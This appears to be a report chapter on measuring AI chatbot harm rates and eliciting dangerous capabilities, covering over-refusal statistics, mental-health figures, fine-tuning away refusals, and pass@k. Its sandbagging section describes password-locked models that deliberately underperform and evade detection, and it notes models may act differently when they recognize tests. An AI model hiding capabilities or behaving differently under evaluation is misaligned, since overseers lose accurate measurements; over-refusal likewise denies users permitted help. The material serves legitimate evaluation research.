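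Some everyday harms, such as stalking, involve a user who wants to do harm and a victim who never uses the chatbot. Anthropic tests for several of these, including tracking and surveillance, with simulated users who try to steer the model gradually toward a harmful result. Like an attacker seeking a weapon, such users can get more harmful help from a model than an average over ordinary traffic suggests. Frequency still matters because each stalker harms a limited number of people, but the useful rate is how often the model fails when someone is deliberately trying to misuse it.

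A person in crisis may both put pressure on a safeguard and need its protection. For example, a suicidal person who meets a refusal may insist that the question is for a novel. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a test of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because the model was likely to fail in them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. It was right to test long conversations separately, since a model's answer to a short, polite question about suicide would reveal little about how it responds to the fortieth message of a desperate conversation.

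### The cost of refusing

A chatbot that refuses every question about medication never recommends a wrong dose, but it also leaves a parent with a feverish child guessing how much to give. Developers therefore also report an over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests on sensitive subjects that the model declines. Anthropic measures it with prompts from the same policy areas and languages as its harmful requests. The table gives both rates for four models, through the API (the interface on which other companies build their products) without a system prompt, and on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service, with its system prompt.

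| Model | Harmless replies, API | Over-refusals, API | Harmless replies, Claude.ai | Over-refusals, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |

All these numbers measure the model on prompts that Anthropic selected. They don't show how often users send such prompts, and Anthropic ran the tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production.

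On Claude.ai, every model gave fewer harmful replies and refused more harmless requests. For Fable 5.1, harmful replies fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, while over-refusals rose from zero to 0.34%. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the mix of requests. Suppose users send 100 harmless requests on sensitive subjects for every harmful one, and the test rates hold in real use. Among 1,000 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones, the system prompt would prevent about 49 harmful replies and cause 340 needless refusals, or about seven for each harmful reply prevented. Most people would accept seven needless refusals to keep one person from getting instructions for violence, but perhaps not to prevent one slightly too detailed answer about cannabis.

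Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in work with software tools, the model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than the other models compared, but also refused malicious requests least often. By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. A reader who saw only one of the two rates could mistake either model for a clear improvement or a clear decline, depending on which rate it was.

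However, this trade-off is not fixed. On Claude.ai, Fable 5.1 performed as well as Fable 5 on harmful requests, with little more than half as many over-refusals. A model that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones can improve on both measures, but developers need to track both to detect that improvement.

Both rates also depend on how strict the grader is. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly, and it flagged many replies for their procedural detail even though they discouraged drug use. A nurse at a needle exchange might consider some of them good answers, so the 5.33% doesn't measure how often the model put someone in more danger.

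### Counting people in distress

A large service produces bad replies every day, and its developer has records of the conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress, and measurements of how a GPT-5 update had changed the replies they get. The first two columns of figures cover the users, and the last two cover the model.

| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired replies in real traffic | Good replies on a hard test, before and after |
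|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 50% → 97% |

OpenAI called the conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare". Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) reports critics' reply that, with 800 million weekly users, such shares amount to hundreds of thousands of people. Of 800 million users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* led with the count, "millions of people". Both descriptions are accurate, and readers need the percentage to compare services and the count to judge how much help people need.

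The shares of users don't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. Some people in any large population are suicidal, so the figure could be the same 0.15% for a chatbot that answered all of them perfectly. Calculating a behavior rate also requires the share of those conversations in which ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI published how much that share had fallen, but not the share itself.

OpenAI chose the hard test's examples because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The size of the improvement also differs between the test and real traffic. On the psychosis and mania test, undesired replies fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%, compared with a 65% drop in traffic. For emotional reliance, the drop was 94% on the test and about 80% in traffic. For suicide and self-harm, it was 61% on the test, slightly less than in traffic.

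Situations this rare are hard to count. If seven of 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that finds all seven and wrongly flags just 0.5% of the others will flag about 57 people, roughly eight times the true number. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve. Judging the replies is also hard. The clinicians who rated them for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

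Even a perfect count of bad replies doesn't show how many users were harmed, because a chat log doesn't record what the user did next. In *GPT 5.5*, about a later OpenAI model, Mowshowitz complains that the company's mental-health tests check only whether a reply violated its policy. He most wants to know whether the reply helped or harmed the user. His objection applies to almost every rate of bad replies. Developers can see and count these replies, but they need separate evidence, such as follow-up studies or medical records, to link them to actual harm.

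### Per message, per conversation or per user

OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania is seven times as high per user as per message, since a person who shows signs of either also sends many ordinary messages. For suicide, the share of users counts explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. A weekly rate of 0.15% of users is also 0.15% a year if the same people are in crisis every week, but it comes to nearly 8% of a stable group of users over a year if they are different people each week.

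The choice of denominator can decide which model looks safest. Imagine three chatbots, each with 1,000 users who have ten conversations of ten replies.

| Chatbot | Harmful replies | Conversations with any | Users with any | Per reply | Per conversation | Per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| B | 200 | 50 | 50 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 5% |
| C | 300 | 80 | 10 | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1% |

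A is the safest per reply, B per conversation and C per user. Each reply that gives a wrong dose can do separate damage, so that harm is best measured per reply, which favors A. When a single exposure does all the harm, such as revealing a user's secret to an abusive partner, the share of users affected matters more, which favors C. But C also gives each of its ten affected users thirty harmful replies, which could be the worst outcome if the replies reinforce a delusion. No single rate shows this concentration, so an evaluator who suspects it should also report how the harmful replies are spread among users.

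Real results show a similar reversal. In Anthropic's child-safety tests on the API, Opus 5 gave harmless replies to 100% of single harmful requests and Sonnet 5 to 99.95%. In longer conversations, where every reply has to be appropriate, Sonnet 5 scored 88% and Opus 5 86%, though the margins of error overlap. Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% on single requests and 84% on conversations. Length alone would not explain such a large drop. If each reply had an independent 0.1% chance of failure, a ten-reply conversation would go wrong about 1% of the time, but Fable 5.1 failed 16% of its conversations. The simulated users in the longer test build up to what they want, which a test of single requests leaves out.

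Two rates for the same model can also measure different things, so one can't be substituted for the other. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. That figure is a share of all sessions and includes both correct and mistaken blocks. Fable 5's over-refusal rate of 0.59% on Claude.ai is a share of harmless test prompts on sensitive subjects.

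### Harm that falls on a few people

An average can improve while the people most at risk get no safer. Suppose 5% of the invented chatbot's medication questions come from people with kidney disease, who need lower doses of many drugs, and 30% of the replies to them are harmful. Those 25,000 people a day receive 7,500 of the 10,000 harmful replies. Everyone else faces a rate of about 0.5%, so the 2% average matches neither group's rate. If the developer eliminated every harmful reply to people without kidney disease, the average would fall to 1.5%, but kidney patients would be in the same danger as before.

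A high overall score can hide frequent failures in one subject. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, gave harmless replies to 97.84% of harmful requests overall but failed on more than a quarter of those about illegal drugs, according to hugobowne's *Section 8*, a summary of the model's system card. With sixteen subjects of equal size, a 25% failure rate in one lowers the overall score by only 1.6 percentage points.

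This is a strong objection to a single average, but the remedy is to measure a separate rate for each group or subject with a particular reason for concern. Asking whether the chatbot can ever give a kidney patient a wrong dose would not help, because the answer is yes for healthy people too. Developers already test some groups and subjects separately. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers its GPT-6.1 Terra model, includes separate tests for users under 18 and for mental health. But evaluators have to think of each group beforehand, and a developer often doesn't know which users have kidney disease.

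If a chatbot encourages a suicidal person and that person dies, the developer can't answer the family by pointing out that this happens in only one conversation in ten million. A rate helps a developer choose between models and decide where to work first, but it doesn't settle whether the company was at fault. That depends on what the company knew, what it could have prevented, and what prevention would have required. A company that knows about an easily corrected failure and doesn't fix it is to blame for the resulting harm, however rare.

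If developers withheld every chatbot that could ever contribute to a death, they could not release any general-purpose chatbot. A chatbot that refused to talk to anyone in distress might also leave some people without the only help they would have sought. The sensible response is to investigate each death individually, as air-accident investigators do with a crash, and to keep measuring how often harmful replies occur. An investigation can find a failure that no test covered, and later measurements can show whether the correction made such replies less common among the many users who never report one.

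## How much effort to put into drawing out a capability

To estimate how often a chatbot harms its users, an evaluator should test the product those users have. An attacker would modify the product, so a capability test has to include some of the work an attacker might do. If evaluators do too little of this elicitation, they may clear a model that later gives someone dangerous help. If they do far more than any plausible attacker could, they may hold back a useful model over a danger that hardly anyone could bring about. They also have to decide when to stop, since there is always another prompt or tool to try.

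### The steps from 0 to 14

The invented chatbot completed none of its 40 proxy tasks as released, but completed 14 after elicitation. Suppose its evaluators applied the usual methods in order, keeping each change as they added the next.

| Step | What the evaluators do | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Test the released product, with one attempt per task | 0 |
| Remove refusals | Switch to the helpful-only version | 3 |
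| Improve prompts | Add worked examples and explain the scoring | 4 |
| Add tools and a scaffold | Provide a command line, web search and repeated steps | 8 |
| Allow more computation | Raise the budget twentyfold and allow ten attempts per task | 11 |
| Fine-tune | Train the model further on similar tasks | 14 |

The model could do the first three tasks but had refused to. An evaluator at the company can load a helpful-only version, while an outsider with the weights has to train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this to gpt-oss, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model stayed about as capable on general tests. How much this step helps depends on the subject. The released gpt-oss scored zero on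 a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused them all, but it never refused the team's hacking tasks.

Better prompts explain the task and show the model what a good answer looks like. METR (2026) recommends also telling an agent its budget and how evaluators will score it, since people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's.

The next four tasks come from tools and a scaffold. The simplest scaffold is a loop in which the model takes an action, receives the result and takes another. More elaborate ones add, for example, a second copy of the model that advises on strategy, but they don't always help. In February, METR (2026) compared Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI offer, with its own default scaffolds. Neither product outperformed the default scaffolds with the two models tested, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

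Evaluators then raise the token budget, which limits how much text (counted in tokens, or pieces of words) the model can read and write during an attempt. A long attempt can exceed what the model can take in at once, so the scaffold replaces older parts of the record with a summary. Finally, evaluators fine-tune the model on tasks that resemble the 40. They have to keep the 40 tasks themselves out of the training data, or the model could score well by memorizing answers.

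The gain from each step depends on the order of the steps. A larger budget might have added nothing before the model had tools to use it on. The result also depends on when evaluators stop. With the threshold T at 10 tasks, evaluators who stopped after adding tools would have reported a score of 8 and placed the model below the threshold.

### Counting several attempts

From the fourth step on, the evaluators count a task as completed if any of ten attempts succeeds. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

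pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nobody knows p, so evaluators run n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes, c. Simply using c/n in place of p gives an answer that is too low on average when k is more than 1. The usual estimator avoids this problem:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of groups of k attempts that contain no success. Each group is itself a set of k independent attempts, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average.

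Suppose a model succeeds once in 20 attempts and the evaluators want pass@10. The formula gives

1 − C(19, 10) / C(20, 10) = 1 − 92,378 / 184,756 = 0.5

A group of ten contains half of the 20 attempts, so it has an even chance of including the one that worked. Using 1/20 for p would have given a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.50.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off. If p is 5%, the true pass@10 is 0.40, but 36% of the time a set of 20 attempts will contain no successes and the estimate will be zero. The formula also can't estimate pass@k when k is larger than the number of attempts that evaluators ran. Estimating pass@1000 from 20 attempts requires an assumption about how pass@k changes as k grows.

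Evaluators have to calculate pass@k for each task before averaging. A model that succeeds on 5% of single attempts across 40 tasks might always complete two tasks and never the other 38, in which case further attempts add nothing. Or it might have a 5% chance of completing each task, in which case it would complete about 16 of them given ten attempts at each.

### When the best attempt is the one to count

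Pass@k is a fair measure of the threat from an attacker who can recognize a success and tolerate the failures. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per task to reach 75% on professional-level hacking challenges. They thought a well-resourced group could feasibly make that many tries when searching open-source code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay undetected on a live system.

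Retries can reveal a great deal of capability when a computer can check the answers. METR cites earlier research in which the success rate of AlphaCode, a programming system, rose from almost 0% with one attempt to over 15% with a thousand and over 30% with a million. Without such a check, the attacker has to pick out the good answer. In another study METR cites, common methods for doing this, such as taking the most frequent answer, stopped improving after several hundred samples. Wallace and colleagues found no gain from using majority answers on a set of multiple-choice biology questions.

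A model's best attempt at medical advice is a misleading measure of what a patient gets from a single reply. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit many answers to each problem and credited the best one. When they counted only the first or last answer, with no feedback along the way, scores fell on most of their tests. The drop was largest on medical questions, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it.

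Between these extremes, evaluators can report what a success costs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, defines cost per success as the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. AISI's hacking runs of up to 50 million tokens averaged about $10 each. At that price, a task that works once in 20 attempts costs about $200 per success, which most criminals could afford. If each attempt took a month to check in a laboratory, a success at the same rate would take 20 months on average.

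Suppose the invented model completes 14 tasks at least once when given ten attempts at each, but only 9 on a typical single attempt. If T is 10, the model crosses the threshold only for an attacker who can retry. The evaluators should decide which attacker to assume before they see the scores, because afterwards they will know which choice lets the company release the model.

### How scores change with the budget

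McFadyen and colleagues ran six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with far larger budgets than usual. They gave each model five runs per task without feedback and five with feedback on whether each answer was right. They also split the same total budget among ten shorter runs, to see whether separate attempts did better than one long one. The table gives averages across models, with scores in percent.

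| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | One long run → ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 62.5 → 65.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 41.7 → 60.6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 65.7 → 72.0 |
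| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 67.3 → 70.1 |
| HealthBench Hard (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 50.1 → 78.4 |

With the usual budget, evaluators missed much of what the models could do in mathematics and expert knowledge, but almost nothing in software engineering, where they already allow long runs. The mathematics figure comes from only twelve problems, and the gains varied widely between models. Splitting the budget into shorter runs helped most on questions the models answered from knowledge, without tools. It lowered performance on some tasks, and three of the newer models did worse at mathematics with ten short runs than with one long one. No single way of using a budget is therefore always best, and evaluators who try only one may miss part of what a model can do.

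Longer runs help more consistently on hacking tasks. In AISI's tests with Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. Longer tasks need more tokens, so the hardest ones are the first that a model can't finish on a small budget. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours for its simulated attack on a company network, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

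Token budgets also affect how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models make better use of large budgets. AISI found that the growth trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that tests every generation with the same small budget could therefore be late to notice that its models are approaching a threshold.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI study of seven models released up to February 2026, tested two simulated attacks of 32 and 7 steps. Scores rose by about the same amount each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no plateau. McFadyen and colleagues later found that two of five models leveled off on the 32-step attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had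 already completed most of the steps.

More tokens don't help an agent that is committed to the wrong plan. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents tasked with training another model. When the target was school mathematics, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget, and the last 11 million tokens added 2.1 points. On harder targets, the agents spent the extra tokens refining their initial strategy and soon stopped improving. When scores level off as the budget grows, the agent may therefore have reached the limit of only one approach, and a hint or a different scaffold might raise them further.

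### A worst-case test of an open model

OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. A company can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, so before the release Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker who had expert staff, good training software, specialized data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

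For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and to find errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. They also trained it on other specialist material. The model had refused the questions about biological threats, but after training it beat the expert baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at debugging protocols. It beat OpenAI's o3 model by one point on one of the company's own biology tests and did worse than o3 on the rest.

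Training on 264 hacking challenges achieved much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and gpt-oss completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. The team also tried training it to imitate a stronger model's solutions and having it choose among several possible next steps, but none of these methods added more than four points. Most failures came from general weaknesses that the hacking training did not correct, such as poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early.

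According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded from this work that the model did not reach the High level in either area. This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because the testers did what a capable attacker would do and had better training methods than most attackers. However, Wallace and colleagues list reasons they may have underestimated the model's capability. Their training data was limited, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The result also dates from August 2025, and people can still download gpt-oss and run it with tools that did not exist then.

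### Capabilities that a model hides

Prompts, tools and larger budgets help a model that is trying to do the task, but a sandbagging model deliberately underperforms, and evaluators may not be able to tell. To study this problem, researchers in 2024 began using password-locked models, which are trained to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers use the password to measure what the model can do, then check whether other methods recover that performance without it.

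*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams. The first trained five models, two of which hid abilities behind passwords. The other three were honest, but the team gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. The second team had to find the sandbaggers. It spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and measuring the models' internal activity, but it classified only one of the five models correctly and accused all three honest ones. One sandbagger, Cedar, had learned to imitate a weaker model so well that its transcripts contained nothing suspicious.

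The second team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct solution to a task recovered everything it had been hiding on that test. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak, the other sandbagger, but a later analysis found it would have worked there too. Training the models to stop refusing recovered nothing. A helpful-only version can therefore still hide an ability, and evaluators who suspect sandbagging need to train on the task itself.

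The same training also raised some honest models' scores, by ten points in one case, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly. An evaluator who wants to know what an attacker could get from a model doesn't need to know whether an ability was hidden or undeveloped, as long as the attacker could fine-tune the model too. But scores after training can overstate the ability a model had before. Training on one demonstration raised Oak's score by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13.

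The results may also be too encouraging. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags without being trained to. Their tests also had clear right answers, and supplying even one correct solution is harder when no person knows how to do the task.

### Whether a finite effort can give an upper bound

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, says a capability evaluation should produce an upper bound on how high particular models will score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. The measure might be the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model plants in a company's code each month. Evaluators choose the measure, build a proxy task, elicit the best performance they can on it, and extrapolate to the real risk.

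In this account, elicitation has to bound two things. One is what people could draw out of the model by prompting it, building scaffolds or training it further. Evaluators attempt this themselves and argue that they are at least as good at it as attackers would be. Clymer gives the example of a hundred full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the lone terrorists likely to try and are probably more skilled.

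Evaluators also need to consider what the model might do without anyone asking. Something in deployment could trigger dangerous behavior that never appeared in testing, for example if the model had been sandbagging. To rule this out, evaluators can argue that the model is unlikely to sandbag, perhaps because it can't find a plausible way to do it or because its scores fit the trend of earlier models. They can also train it on similar tasks and argue that the training would have removed any sandbagging.

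Clymer's aim is the right one for a safety decision, but a test alone can't achieve it. The capability C(a) is the highest score over all the setups that an actor could afford. Let M be the highest score over the setups that evaluators tried. If the actor could afford all of those, then

M ≤ C(a)

because adding more setups can raise a maximum but never lower it. The test therefore gives a lower bound. To use M as an upper bound as well, evaluators need a further premise, that no setup within the actor's means would score higher than the best one they tried. The evidence for that premise comes mostly from comparing the two sides' skill, money and time.

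That comparison can be convincing when people can use the model only through the company's servers. Company specialists who spend a month and a million dollars on it have probably done more than a lone amateur could in the same month. The comparison is much less convincing when the attacker is a state program, or when the weights are open and thousands of researchers can work on them for years. Clymer limits the argument to deployments that don't change and acknowledges that a red team, which plays the attackers' part, can't match the whole open-source community.

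Ruling out what a model might do on its own is harder, because evaluators can't compare themselves with a known opponent. Training a model on human examples may miss strategies that suit a machine better. Clymer notes that AI agents in one set of research tasks checked their score about eight times as often as people did. Evaluators also can't check whether they have drawn out everything a newly trained model can do. Taylor and colleagues knew they had recovered all of Cedar's hidden abilities only because they had the password, and no one has a password for a newly trained model.

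### When to stop

Many evaluators stop when the score stops rising. METR calls this the score at a "practical plateau" and notes that the measure is undefined if the curve never flattens. McFadyen and colleagues made the rule precise. They compared the score y at the full budget B with the score at half of it:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

This gives g, the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. Remaining growth counted as weak if g was below one percentage point. By this rule, all six models on TerminalBench and all ten on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving when the tests ended. AISI is working on a similar rule based on whether a larger budget still lets the model solve new tasks.

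Another option is to stop raising the token budget where Irregular's measure, cost per success, is lowest. Cost per success is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish anything, falls as the budget grows, and rises again when extra tokens only prolong runs that will fail anyway. The budget at the lowest point is sensible for studying criminals who want to limit their costs, but too small for studying a government willing to pay a hundred times more for one success.

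The actor's resources are therefore a better limit. Evaluators should keep going until they have used as many resources as the actor in the threat scenario could, and stop earlier only if the curve is flat under several different scaffolds. This can take little effort when the actor is a lone amateur. No evaluator can fully match a state's resources, so the developer has to add a safety margin to cover the difference.

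A margin is easier to judge in resources than in points. Suppose the invented model gains one task with every doubling of the budget. To get from 14 tasks to a threshold of 20, an attacker would need six doublings, or 64 times the computation. A run that costs $10 now would then cost $640, so the margin offers little reassurance. The estimate also assumes that the trend continues and that nobody finds a better scaffold, which could close the gap without a larger budget. These uncertainties led Anthropic to give up its fixed buffer in 2024.

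Repeated testing lets developers use smaller margins, because each result has to hold only until the next test. They can rerun the tests when tools improve or computation gets cheaper, and tighten the safeguards if the score has risen. This works for a model on the developer's servers. If the model's weights have been published, a later test may show that it has become more dangerous, but the developer can do little about it.

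### What the European Union's Code asks for

Developers that sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* agree in Appendix 3 to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation and to minimize the risk of both under-elicitation and sandbagging. The appendix lists most of the methods in the invented example, including fine-tuning. Evaluators have to match the attackers in each scenario and also the way people are expected to use the model, with equivalent scaffolds and tools. The European Commission cites this passage among the provisions that apply when models act as agents.

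The Appendix also gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. It says evaluators should have enough computation for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and enough engineering help to find software bugs and refusals that lower the score. Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at intervals set by time or the amount of computation used.

The Appendix doesn't specify a token budget, a number of attempts or how flat the curve must be. A fixed number would soon be out of date, while "state of the art" rises as methods improve, but that standard leaves room for dispute about whether a developer did enough. Following the Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law. The Commission could begin to enforce that law on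 August 2, 2026.

Developers differed greatly in how much they disclosed about elicitation in their 2025 reports. That November, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight companies' reports with the Code's elicitation rules and found relevant methods in three. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported helpful-only versions and the best of five attempts in some weapons tests. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported the best of twelve attempts at hacking tasks but did not specify which of its tests used custom training. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google reported between 10 and 50 attempts at hacking tasks. The institute found no mention of elicitation in the reports from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

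Because of these gaps, an outsider can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. The gaps don't prove that the other five companies failed to do the work, since a company may do more than it discloses and the Code binds only those that sign it. Even among the three that gave details, scores based on 5, 12 and 50 attempts are not comparable. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against a proposed reporting standard, recommended that developers document their elicitation in more detail.

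### Why the same effort would spoil a behavior rate

Imagine that the evaluators used these methods to estimate how often the invented chatbot gives harmful medication advice. In the version that lapses occasionally, 2% of the replies to medication questions are harmful, and the behavior rate R is 0.02%. If the evaluators sampled ten replies to each question and counted the question as harmful whenever any of them was, the 2% would become

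1 − (1 − 0.02)^10 ≈ 18%

and they would report about 0.18%, nine times the true rate. In the version that always gets one question wrong, ten samples would give the same result as one, and they would report the correct 0.02%. Two chatbots that harm the same number of people would appear to differ ninefold, because users receive one reply and the test counted the worst of ten.

Other steps would distort the rate in directions that are hard to predict. Removing refusals would produce harmful replies that users of the real product never see. A larger budget or a web search might prevent errors and make the chatbot look safer than the version most people use. Fine-tuning would change the behavior the evaluators wanted to measure.

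The Code's list of elicitation methods covers propensities as well as capabilities, which makes this mistake easy to make. For measuring a rate, the useful part is the requirement to match expected use. Evaluators should test the chatbot with the settings, tools and safeguards its users have, and take one reply where a user would get one. They can still spend a lot of effort, but it should go into finding realistic questions, grading the answers well and keeping the model from recognizing the test.

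## How to estimate a behavior rate on ordinary use

The most direct way to estimate a behavior rate is to draw conversations at random from the deployed product, grade them, and divide the number of harmful ones by the total. For a rare behavior, this requires a very large sample and an unusually accurate grader. Before a release there are no such conversations, so a developer has to forecast the rate. A forecast based on tests may be wrong because the model could behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested.

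### Choosing the conversations

An evaluator starts by defining the population, which means choosing the product, users and weeks to cover and whether to count replies, conversations or users. Every unit in that population should have the same chance of being sampled, but a developer's usable records rarely cover everyone. For a study of ChatGPT, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and conversations with attached files, so their rates describe only the remaining conversations. If many people switch to a temporary chat before asking about a sensitive prescription, such a sample will miss those questions, and the evaluator can't tell from the sample that they are missing.

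An evaluator who replays old prompts should keep the deployed system prompt, tools and filters, and grade what the user would have received. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, gave far fewer harmful replies with Claude.ai's system prompt than without a system prompt. The temperature should also stay at its deployed setting. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to get steadier scores, because that can change the model's behavior. The invented chatbot that fails on 2% of medication questions might get all of them right at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next word.

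The sample should include real users' jailbreak attempts at the rate they occur, but exclude prompts that testers wrote to make the model fail. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 prompts in a sample come from testers, and 10% of those prompts get harmful replies. That adds 100 harmful replies to the roughly 20 from ordinary users, and raises the estimate from 0.02% to 0.12%. The testers' results are worth reporting separately.

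Evaluators can also sample some kinds of conversation more heavily than others, as long as they reweight the results. In the chatbot that lapses, 1% of conversations concern medication. If evaluators grade 50,000 of those and 50,000 others, they will find about 1,000 harmful replies, all in the medication group. The raw share is 1%, fifty times too high. Weighting each group by its share of traffic gives

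R = 0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.0002

which is the right answer, and a far more precise one than a simple random sample of the same size would give. The risk lies in the group that evaluators expected to be harmless. Each conversation there stands for many more in the traffic, so a single harmful reply among those 50,000 would add 0.002 percentage points, a tenth of the whole estimate. Evaluators therefore need to sort the conversations accurately and know how common each kind is.

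### How precise the estimate is

At a true rate of 0.02%, a simple random sample of 100,000 conversations contains about 20 harmful ones. If evaluators find exactly 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.012% to 0.031%. Intervals computed this way should contain the true rate in 95% of samples. On a service with 50 million conversations a day, this range corresponds to roughly 6,000 to 15,000 harmful conversations daily.

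The precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of harmful cases, not the number of conversations. To estimate the rate to within a tenth of its value, evaluators need about 384 harmful cases. At a rate of about one case per 5,000 conversations, that takes 1.9 million conversations.

The usual shortcut for a confidence interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that errors follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. When the behavior is rare, even 10,000 can be too few: with two harmful conversations in 10,000, the shortcut gives an interval that starts below zero, while an exact calculation gives 0.002% to 0.072%. Evaluators need other methods for behaviors too rare to appear in the sample.

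Comparing two versions takes more data than measuring one. Suppose an update halves the rate, and samples of 100,000 conversations contain 20 cases before the update and 10 after. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 21 cases, so the developer can't rule out that nothing improved. To have an 80% chance of detecting the halving, the developer would need about 235,000 conversations from each version. Developers can calculate this sample size before collecting data, for example with *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results.

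Miller recommends giving both versions the same questions and analyzing the difference between their results on each question. This reduces the random variation that comes from which questions were chosen, and it helps most when the two versions tend to fail on the same questions.

### Cases that are not independent

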